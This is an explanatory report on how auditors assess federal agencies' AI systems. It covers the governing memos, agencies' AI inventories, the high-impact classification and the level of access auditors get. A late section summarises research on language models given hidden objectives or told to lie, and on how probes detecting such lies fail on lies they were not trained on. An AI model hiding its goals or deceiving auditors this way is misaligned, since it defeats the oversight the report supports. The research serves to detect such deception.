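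The framework is also voluntary, so an agency that ignores it does not break any rule. GAO can still cite the framework because the Yellow Book allows auditors to use good practice as criteria.

### The first White House rules

The binding rules began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. It required agencies to follow nine principles when they design, buy or use AI outside defence and national security. The principles call for AI to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. The order did not specify how accurate a system must be, and it left such details to OMB.

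OMB provided most of the criteria in March 2024, under President Biden, in memorandum M-24-10. The memo listed practices that agencies had to adopt by 1 December 2024. It had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. The next administration merged these into a single "high-impact" category, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. For AI that affected rights, agencies also had to look for unfair disparities between groups and notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies had to get an independent evaluation for both categories, but another office of the same agency could do it.

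M-24-10 lasted about a year. On 3 April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought replaced it with M-25-21, a memo titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The trade publication MeriTalk noted that the new memo closely followed the old one. Its tone differs, though, and it directs agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

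### What M-25-21 requires

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Agencies must:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions, and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data may instead send the system queries and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results.
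2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the system's purpose, data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and schedule for reassessment. It also includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harmful effects and for changes in its performance, data or use.
4. Train the staff who operate it, and assess whether they can interpret its output.
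5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

Some of these practices are easy to audit. For example, an auditor can check whether an official signed the impact assessment before deployment. Requirements that use words such as "suitable", "practicable" and "appropriate" are harder to audit, because an agency can argue that an appeal or a fail-safe was not appropriate in its case. Like GAO's framework, the memo has no numerical thresholds, so an agency could follow all seven practices with a model that is often wrong, as long as it had tested the model and an official had accepted the risk. The memo tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly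 reduce its risks, but it leaves that judgement to the agency.

The independent review falls well short of a third-party audit. The reviewer must work within the agency and must not have taken part in developing the system, but could still belong to the office that runs it. The official who decides whether to accept the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but does not have to act on them.

#### Waivers and exemptions

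An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of the practices for a particular system, but must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

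This paper trail helps auditors, but the chief AI officer who grants waivers also has the job of promoting AI. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Some agencies have added their own limits. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer has certified them. People who may encounter the AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Scale and duration have no numerical limits, so a pilot could run for a long time before an auditor could say it had broken the rule.

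Memo M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices. It also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. GAO's auditors could apply their own framework to an IRS tax filter made of hand-written rules, but they could not fault the IRS for ignoring the memo.

The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit because of an untested model cannot rely on the memo alone in court. Enforcement depends mostly on OMB and auditors.

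### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. They were supposed to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their published inventories.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to document among the agencies that gave details. It had deployed 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and filled in nine compliance fields for them. It also retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

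NASA's spokesperson said the agency's single high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards. But NASA reported in its own inventory that staff were still developing the monitoring procedures and had not completed the independent review. An auditor would give more weight to the inventory because it is more specific and runs against the agency's interest.

The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one of its high-impact AI uses as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown at the time. It uses a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database.

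FedScoop found almost no waivers. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool did not need a waiver because the department had not classed it as high-impact.

These results come from agencies' own statements, and a completed field in an inventory does not prove that anyone tested the system well. Agencies' reports of missing reviews are more convincing, because they have little reason to invent them. Agencies also had more than a year to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that they had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

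In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that most AI used in hiring falls outside the high-impact category of M-25-21, which was still the governing policy. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) notes that these tools would then not have to follow the minimum practices. OPM narrowed the criteria for these tools without changing the text of M-25-21.

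### Technical standards: NIST and ISO

When GAO held its forum, technical standards for AI hardly existed. Two important ones appeared in 2023.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework that January. It is voluntary, and any organisation can use it. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" means working out what the system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. For the tax model, mapping might identify a risk that the model wrongly flags self-employed people. Measuring would show how often this happens, and managing might mean changing the threshold or dropping the model.

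NIST's framework has the same gap as GAO's, because it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. It calls for regular assessment by people other than the system's front-line developers, but they can be internal experts. In 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which covers risks such as confidently stated falsehoods. This makes NIST's guidance a better source than GAO's 2021 framework for questions about chatbots.

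In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets the requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that follows the standard must assess the risks of its AI and its effects on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. It also chooses controls from a list and must justify leaving any out.

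An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, but not that it meets NIST's framework. But a certified vendor could still sell the IRS a model that flags the wrong returns, if the vendor had a process for finding and correcting such faults.

M-25-21 mentions neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can use either as an example of good practice, but has a much stronger case if the agency adopted it as policy or wrote it into a contract.

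### Defence and intelligence

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Their definitions give auditors a little more to work with. "Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate judgement over AI and remain answerable for what it does. "Equitable" means that they take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias. A traceable system has methods, data sources and documentation that experts can understand and audit. A reliable system has a well-defined use and is tested throughout its life. People can switch off a governable system if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

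In 2021 the department made these principles part of a broader approach called Responsible AI. Its 2022 plan for carrying it out assigned 64 lines of effort to particular offices, according to a review GAO published in October 2026. Those assignments are far easier to audit than the principles, because an auditor can ask the named office whether it did the work.

In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy that put speed first. GAO reports that, under this strategy, Responsible AI means using models without usage policies (vendors' terms forbidding certain uses) that might restrict lawful military applications. An auditor could therefore judge the same model differently under the 2020 and 2026 definitions. For example, if a vendor bars its model from choosing targets without human approval, the restriction supports the 2020 idea that people should exercise judgement over AI, but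 it could count against the model under the 2026 strategy.

The strategy also made objectivity a main criterion for buying models. Like fairness, objectivity needs a definition before anyone can audit it.

GAO could still audit the department, because the earlier guidance assigned duties and the department had its own objectives. One finding, which did not depend on any theory of responsible AI, was that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

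The intelligence agencies have had their own ethical principles and a more detailed ethics framework since mid-2020. The framework includes technical questions for assessing a system, and GAO drew on it for several of its own practices. M-25-21 encourages but does not require intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices, so an auditor there depends more on internal guidance. In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

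### Comparing the sources of criteria

None of the documents in the table below requires an agency to have its AI audited by someone from outside the agency.

| Document | Who is bound | What it requires | Must an outsider check? | What an auditor can cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Most agencies, outside defence and national security | Nine principles | No | The principles, usually with a more specific rule |
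| M-24-10 (March 2024 to April 2025) | Most agencies, for AI affecting rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment, checks for disparities, notice to people affected | No; another office of the agency could | Breaches while it was in force |
| M-25-21 (2025) | Most agencies, for high-impact AI; intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices | Seven minimum practices | No; the reviewer works within the agency | Missing tests, assessments, signatures or waiver records |
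| GAO framework (2021) | Nobody | 31 recommended practices | No, though GAO wrote it partly for outside auditors | Practices the agency did not follow |
| NIST framework (2023) | Nobody, unless a policy or contract adopts it | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | No; internal experts are enough | Good practice, or a commitment the agency made |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that choose it or agree to it by contract | A management system for AI | Only to obtain a certificate | Gaps in an organisation's processes |
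| Defense principles and 2022 plan | The Defense Department | Five principles and 64 lines of effort | No, but Congress can ask GAO to | Work that a named office did not do |
| Intelligence principles and framework (2020) | Intelligence agencies, as guidance | Ethical principles and questions about each system | No | Departures from the agencies' own guidance |

### How a change of administration changes the criteria

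An agency might have used a model since 2023 to flag benefit claims as fraudulent without ever writing an impact assessment or telling claimants when the model contributed to a refusal. At the start of January 2025, an auditor could have reported both failures as breaches of M-24-10, unless the agency had an extension or a waiver.

By June 2025 the auditor could no longer have reported the missing assessment or the missing notice as a breach of OMB's rules. M-25-21 had dropped the separate duty to notify people, and agencies had until April 2026 to document the practices it kept. After that deadline, with the model and the agency's conduct still unchanged, the missing assessment was a breach again if the model counted as high-impact, but the missing notice was not.

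Voluntary standards can change too. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

Statutes are more durable than White House rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and agencies must publish plans for complying with that guidance every two years until 2036. A new administration can rewrite the guidance, but only Congress can remove the requirement to issue it. GAO's framework also survives a change of President because GAO is part of the legislative branch. Executive Order 13960 has survived too, and OMB still tells agencies to follow it in M-25-21.

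An auditor can protect a finding by basing it on more than one source of criteria. In the benefits example, the missing impact assessment also departs from the risk management practice in GAO's framework, and the agency may have promised an assessment in its published compliance plan. If OMB replaced M-25-21 halfway through the audit, the auditor could still report the failure, though the finding would carry less weight than a breach of a current rule.

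## Finding the AI systems and deciding which to audit

An auditor could not apply any of these criteria to the benefits model in that example without knowing that the model existed. Auditors usually start with the agency's own inventory. Executive Order 13960 and a later statute, the Advancing American AI Act, require most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI use cases every year.

### What the inventories contain

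OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list AI that is in development, in trials, in full use or recently retired. This includes AI they built or bought, whether it is a separate product or a feature of other software. If agencies are unsure about a use case, the guidance tells them to include it.

Each entry describes the system's purpose, outputs and data, names any vendor, and states whether the agency considers the use high-impact. For high-impact AI in full use, agencies answer nine more questions on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Most of these are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without giving the results.

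The inventories have large exemptions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Defense officials told GAO that the department had counted 378 use cases by February 2026. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the agency is developing an application for its own use or the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals. Agencies can collectively report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, unless a particular use is high-impact.

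An agency may withhold details that the law protects, but it must publish the rest of the entry. It may not withhold anything to avoid embarrassment. The Justice Department acknowledges that its public inventory is incomplete because of information-sharing restrictions, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. GAO and the inspectors general can ask for the version the agency sent to OMB.

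### The latest totals

The 2025 inventories still provide the latest government-wide totals, and the 445 high-impact uses make up 12.3 percent of their 3,611 entries.

The total includes AI systems that are not in daily use. About 9 percent of the entries describe retired systems, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of the entries that gave a stage were for systems still in development or on trial.

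Growth is even harder to measure. Brookings puts the increase over 2024 at 69 percent, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 percent. They start from different totals for 2024. GovExec uses 1,757, and Brookings' percentage implies about 2,140. Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it began listing research and development projects that it had previously left out, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much.

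The entries vary in quality too. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI, and some listed one tool several times with different risk classifications. Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the entries for deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risks.

### Checking an inventory

Auditors need to check an inventory for both false entries and omissions. They can find false entries, such as the one GAO found in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, by choosing systems from the list and asking to see each one at work. To find omissions, they look for AI systems in records that the agency keeps for other purposes and check whether the inventory lists each one.

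Contracts and payments are a good place to start looking for AI systems, although a contract's title may not mention AI. Budget requests can reveal projects that an agency described as AI when asking for funding. Software records to check include licences, privacy assessments and the security approvals that systems need before they can operate. AI that a vendor adds to an existing product in a routine update may not appear in any of these records, because the agency may not have bought or approved anything new.

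Interviews help fill that gap. If an auditor asks whether an office uses AI, staff may honestly say no because they think of their tool as a spreadsheet or a "risk score". It is often better to ask staff how they decide which case to open first, and then find out where the ranking comes from.

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many systems the inventory is missing. Suppose an agency's inventory has 60 entries, and auditors confirm that all are real. The auditors separately find 25 AI systems through contracts and security approvals, and 20 of those, or 80 percent, appear in the inventory. If the inventory covers the same share of all the agency's AI systems, the agency has about 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 systems, so about 15 are missing. Because this estimate is based on only 25 systems, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 99. It could be even higher if the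 systems without contracts are also the ones that staff forget to report.

### What a register can leave out

A register can list a system but include little about how people use it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first federal AI register, released in November 2025. The paper coded the information in each entry about the technology, the organisation around it and the judgement left to staff.

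About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees. The entries tended to describe what a tool could do and how much time it would save. They rarely explained how staff learned to interpret its output, and many did not mention that it could be wrong. Almost a quarter did not specify the data. The border agency's entry for a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods shows that the tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, but barely describes how officers review the flags.

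The register may also omit whole systems. Only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the Canadian government appear in it. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, though the register may describe it under another name. Auditors should therefore search for systems by function as well as by name.

The study examined only the Canadian register, so staff may have been trained even if an entry doesn't mention training. The US inventory includes questions about training, fail-safes and appeals for high-impact AI in operation. But when an agency answers by picking "yes" from a menu, an auditor learns little more than from a Canadian entry that leaves the subject out.

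### The high-impact test

M-25-21 requires agencies to apply its minimum practices only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to jobs or services, or health and safety.

OMB presumes that some uses of AI, such as pre-employment screening and biometric identification, are high-impact. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official documents for the chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact. Agencies reported overcoming the presumption for 110 use cases in the 2025 inventory.

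In the tax example, the model's score largely determines which households the IRS examines, and an examiner may never see the returns that the model passed over. The IRS could make the usual argument that a person makes the final decision, so the score is only advice to the examiner who decides whether a household owes more. This is a reasonable description of how the final bill is set, but it leaves out how households are selected for examination.

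Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those classed as affecting rights or safety under the Biden administration's rules, 175 kept an equivalent "high-impact" label and 32 did not. The 32 included nine Justice Department law-enforcement uses, among them a tool for sorting threats that reach FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label.

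Offices also interpret the same words differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses from the category when the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept such uses in the category while noting that the output was not the sole basis. The memo's phrase is "a principal basis", which allows for more than one, so Customs and Border Protection's reading fits it better.

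Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. This test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many minor tools that agencies would have to spend time assessing.

### The 2026 memo on hiring

OPM's August 2026 advice on hiring depends on the same phrase. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) told agencies that four groups of uses are generally not high-impact: writing job announcements and related material, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring.

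The second group matters most to applicants because it includes résumé screening. An AI tool might summarise an applicant's record and compare it with the job's requirements, after which an official reads the underlying documents and bases the decision on them. In Kupor's view, the official's review is the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. An appendix applies the same reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

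The memo requires an agency to treat a use of AI as high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without independently reviewing the record, even if the agency's procedures call for a review. An official must also document any decision that a use is not high-impact.

Once a use is outside the high-impact category, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test it before deployment, assess its impact or monitor it for harm. Agencies that use AI in hiring must still verify that it applies veterans' preference correctly and that applicants with disabilities can use the process. They must also keep auditable records and let applicants request reconsideration of an adverse eligibility decision.

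OPM has a decent case for its reading. The test in M-25-21 is what a decision rests on, so merely involving AI is not enough to meet it. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* says hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and calls agencies "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Even Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticised parts of the memo, thought its clear instructions were generally a positive step.

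He objects in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without formally deciding it. A summary and a recommendation will probably influence an official who has many applications to review. An official who handles 300 in four hours has 48 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the documents behind the summary.

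The objection is stronger because this interpretation removes safeguards that include monitoring, which could reveal that officials had stopped reading the files. An auditor can still test whether officials review the files independently. Suppose the auditor rechecks the files and finds that the AI wrongly marked 40 applicants as unqualified and that officials corrected only five of those errors. The agency would struggle to argue that its officials were reaching their own conclusions, and the memo would require it to treat this use of AI as high-impact.

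Auditors of federal hiring lost another criterion in 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its personnel regulations. The guidelines are the source of the 0.8 rule of thumb for impact ratios. A Justice Department legal opinion of 9 June had called them unlawful.

### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, had trouble with both its AI inventory and its classifications. GAO reported in May 2026 that the SBA had published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Until 2023, officials believed the agency had no AI to report. In 2024 they compiled a list but did not publish it, citing poor documentation and staff turnover, according to Executive Gov. Yet the agency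 had spoken publicly about using AI to detect loan fraud, and Senator Joni Ernst wrote that year to ask why some of its uses were missing.

SBA finally published an inventory in March 2026, with seven use cases. That September, its inspector general issued a management advisory on the agency's AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general found a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was not in the inventory. Contract records show that in January 2026 SBA signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis company, for an "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". This was after the December deadline for reporting 2025 use cases to OMB, but two months before SBA published its inventory.

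The inspector general believed that the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. A flag may have serious consequences. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency has suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud, though the Palantir model did not necessarily flag those borrowers. To settle the disagreement, an auditor could trace a sample of the pilot's flags and check whether anyone examined each loan before SBA acted against the borrower.

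The inspector general credited SBA with "initial steps" but found that it had not convened its AI governance board or finished its AI strategy. Two of the advisory's six recommendations were to collect use cases from the whole agency at least once a year and to develop a better process for identifying high-impact ones. The other four covered the board, the strategy and compliance plans, a policy on generative AI, and updates to existing policies on matters such as privacy. SBA agreed with all six, and the inspector general will close them when the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

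### Choosing which systems to audit

When Congress orders an audit of a particular system, the choice is already made. Otherwise auditors have to choose, and the high-impact label is a poor guide by itself because the agency assigns it. A simple alternative is to score each use case from 1 to 3 on five questions and add up the scores:

1. How many people does it affect in a year? Fewer than 1,000 scores 1, up to 100,000 scores 2, and more scores 3.
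2. How severe is an error? An inconvenience scores 1, a moderate loss scores 2, and a threat to someone's livelihood, liberty or health scores 3.
3. How easily can the agency reverse an error? A correction within days scores 1, one that takes weeks or months scores 2, and permanent harm scores 3.
4. How new is the system? A long-established system scores 1, a recently changed one scores 2, and one without a track record scores 3.
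5. Have there been complaints or critical audits? None scores 1, a few scores 2, and a pattern scores 3.

Earlier audits can raise the last score even without public complaints. In September 2026, for example, the tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data-quality checks on high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

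The following three use cases are invented. A mail sorter that has worked for years routes letters from 2 million people, and a mistake delays a reply by three days. A recently updated fraud model stops benefit payments to 40,000 households a year. Restoring a payment takes four months, and 600 households have complained. A new hospital tool that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, covers 6,000 patients a year and has drawn no complaints.

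| Use case | People | Severity | Reversibility | Novelty | Complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sorter | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Fraud model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Sepsis tool | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The auditors can leave the mail sorter for later, though it affects by far the most people. They can choose between the other two by estimating the harm each would cause at a plausible error rate. If 10 percent of the fraud model's flags are wrong, 4,000 households lose their income for four months. If 300 of the hospital's patients develop sepsis and the tool misses 10 percent of them, up to 30 may get treatment late, and some could die.

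The auditors would probably start with the sepsis tool, because a death is irreversible. The lack of complaints about the tool is not very reassuring, since patients may not know it exists. The fraud model would come next, or first if the hospital's doctors already check every patient for sepsis without relying on the tool.

One or two low-scoring systems, picked at random, are also worth auditing each year. The agency supplies much of the information behind the scores, and officials who know that only high-scoring systems are audited have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

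## Getting access to records, data and models

After choosing the sepsis tool, the auditors need enough access to judge it. A company may own the software, the tool was trained on patients' records, and the hospital may have kept few notes on how staff use the alerts. GAO warned in its 2021 framework that users and auditors often cannot see an AI system's inputs or workings. This lack of visibility has several causes, and fixing one may not fix another.

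### Why AI systems are hard to see into

Some models are hard to understand even when nothing is withheld. An auditor can read and judge a rule written by a programmer, such as one that flags a tax return when charitable gifts exceed half of income. A neural network, a common kind of machine-learning model, instead holds thousands to billions of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training, and few of them mean anything on their own. Experts at GAO's 2020 forum said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly, even with full access to the software, data and trained networks. No law or contract can fix that, so auditors have to judge such a model mostly by testing how it behaves.

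Reading a system's code is of limited help to auditors. One forum participant thought a copy of the code could give auditors the detail they need to understand a model. Others said that code review is slow and takes expertise auditors may lack. One of them estimated in 2020 that such an audit might take up to five years, but GAO gives no breakdown of that figure. Software that helps people read code has improved a great deal since then, but a machine-learning system's code mostly describes how to train and run the model. The model's behaviour depends on parameters that the code does not explain.

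Trade secrecy is a different problem, because developers have the information but worry that handing over source code or training methods could let a competitor copy their product. The worry has some basis. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders, using only ordinary query access, worked out a model's characteristics, extracted its training data or trained an imitation. The remedy is a contract that grants access before the agency buys, and a way to inspect the model without taking a copy. GAO's Taka Ariga told FedScoop that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could shield their intellectual property from this discussion.

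Privacy and classification rules restrict access to data, regardless of who owns the model. A right to inspect a vendor's code would not entitle an auditor to take the patient records used with it. Auditors can usually work within privacy limits by running their tests where the records are held, or by using records with the names removed. For classified systems, the audit office needs staff with the right clearances, and it may have to publish much less than it learns.

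Auditors sometimes need records that an agency never kept, and a subpoena cannot help them. Participants in GAO's forum complained that agencies often have no record of when staff accepted, kept or discarded a model's outputs. One wanted a log of every change to a system, going back as much as a decade, showing who made the change, who reviewed it and why. The agency also has to save a snapshot of each version from the start, including its data, parameters and assumptions, so that someone can later reproduce a decision. Without these snapshots, auditors can test the model the agency runs today but not the one it used to refuse a claim three years ago. They can still report the missing records as a finding.

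The last cause is that officials refuse to hand over records that the agency has and an auditor is legally entitled to. Better technology does not help in these cases, and the remedies are legal and political.

### What each level of access can establish

Auditors can work with very different amounts of access, and each kind answers some questions and leaves others open.

| Access | What the auditors get | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
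|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Plans, contracts, test reports, staff accounts | Whether the agency assigned duties, ran tests and set limits | Whether the tests were sound and the system works as staff describe it |
| Black-box queries | Outputs for inputs that the auditors choose | How the system responds to those inputs | Why it responds that way, and what staff do with the output |
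| Logs and data | Past inputs, outputs, changes and staff actions | What happened in real cases, and when | Anything nobody recorded |
| White-box access | Code, parameters and internal computations | Which internal signals drive an output; hidden faults that queries miss | How staff use the system, and often the model's "reasons" |

Suppose auditors suspect that the IRS's tax model is harder on self-employed people. According to the specification, occupation is not one of the model's inputs, and the developers confirm this in interviews. The auditors then submit pairs of invented returns that are identical except that the second includes deductions typical of a small business. The model gives the second return a higher score each time. So in practice the model responds to self-employment, even without occupation as an input.

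The model's higher scores for self-employed people on invented tax returns do not establish that anyone was harmed, because those returns may not resemble real ones. To find out, the auditors need the logs, which show how many self-employed people the model flagged last year and whether examiners opened those cases. With white-box access, the auditors could trace the higher scores to particular deductions, which would help the IRS correct the model. But even with access to every parameter, they would still have to ask the examiners whether they look at anything besides the score.

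White-box work also requires specialists. Participants in the forum suggested that audit offices borrow them, for example through a federal programme that lets universities lend staff to agencies.

### How much access an audit needs

Most outside audits of advanced models have relied on black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that this is not enough, because an auditor who can only send queries may never find the inputs that make a model fail. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for those inputs, or retrain the model slightly to check for abilities it does not normally display. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training methods, documentation and the developer's own test results.

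Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment that supports their view. Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. A team that could see the model's parameters and training data found the objective, and a team limited to queries did not. But the experiment involved only one model and a handful of people, and queries are worst at finding faults like hidden objectives. Federal auditors usually have more ordinary questions, so the result may not apply to most of their work.

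Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps auditors answer different questions. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and the probe's size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Each further level added a hidden layer, one of the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

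#### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into two classes, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large.

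Auditors can measure the gap between groups without seeing the model's parameters, as long as they can collect enough of its outputs. In the earlier example, the tax model flags 3 percent of returns from low-income households and 1 percent of the rest. If auditors submit *n* test returns from each group, the margin of error on that two-point gap is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/*n* + 0.01 × 0.99/*n*). With 500 returns from each group, the margin is about 1.7 points, so the true gap could be as small as 0.3 points. With 5,000, it is about half a point.

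#### Catching a dishonest answer

In the second task, a developer cheats by answering the auditor's question about one input with the model's real response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changes but still looks plausible. The probe has to tell these responses from honest ones. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

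With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and adding all the hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11, to about 0.69 averaged over all the amounts of data and sizes of probe. An auditor with deep access would therefore still miss a lot of cheating, but an auditor without it would miss all of it, even with more queries.

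#### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four large language models with public parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. A probe given the text and word probabilities of 3,000 exchanges scored 0.90. With one hidden layer as well, it scored 0.92 on 100 exchanges and 0.98 on 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

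These probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding training data often lowered it further. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor should not rely on a lie detector like this when nobody has told the model to lie.

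#### What the results mean for an auditor

The paper's charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the probes' results, and the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact numbers call for some caution. The researchers also did not test access to training data, documents, logs or the parameters themselves, so their results do not refute Casper and colleagues, who emphasize those kinds of access.

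Rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together, for each kind of question auditors need to answer. If a vendor will not open its model, auditors checking whether a system flags some groups more often than others can reasonably settle for a very large number of queries, but that is not enough for auditors who suspect the vendor of faking its answers.

### Writing access into contracts

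GAO's power to subpoena a vendor depends largely on the vendor's contract with the agency. Standard federal contract terms have long let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine a contractor's records that are directly pertinent to the contract. These terms work best for invoices and cost records. A vendor could argue that a model's parameters are not a record of the contract.

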